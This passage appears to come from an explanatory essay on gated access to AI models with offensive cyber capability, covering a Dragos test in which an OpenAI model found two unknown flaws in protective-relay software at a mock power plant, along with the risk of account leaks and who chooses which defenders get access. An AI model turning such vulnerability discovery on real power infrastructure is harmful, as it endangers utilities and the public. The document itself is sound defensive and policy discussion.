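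Dragos, an industrial security company, tested how exposed such software might be. An OpenAI model, given almost no information about a mock power plant, told the control equipment apart from the ordinary computers and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages protective relays, which cut off the current when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed the relays' settings. A supplier that still supports its product can repair flaws like these, but each power company then has to find a safe time to install the update, and a better model doesn't shorten that wait. A company that can't install the update in time has to rely on separating the equipment from other networks and detecting intruders early.

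Another objection is that private companies decide who gets protected. Anthropic picked its partners for Glasswing, and OpenAI decides which applicants count as trusted. Neither company answers to the people whose hospital or government it turns down, and both may be tempted to favour large customers. Foreign defenders have another reason to worry, because the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers.

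Someone still has to keep attackers out, and every additional user makes a leak more likely. If each approved account has a 0.1% chance per year of being stolen or misused, a programme with 50 accounts has about a 5% chance of at least one such case in a year. With 2,000 accounts, the chance is 86%. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so it has to plan for some accounts being stolen or misused. Its hardware keys, approved networks and monitoring are meant for that situation. Anthropic's narrower approach has less of this risk, but more defenders have to wait for access.

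A government could choose which defenders get early access instead, or require the companies to publish their criteria and hear appeals. Requiring published criteria would be easier to introduce, because the American testing centre is too small to vet thousands of applicants. The criteria could also give priority to the maintainers of widely used software, whose repairs protect people with and without early access.
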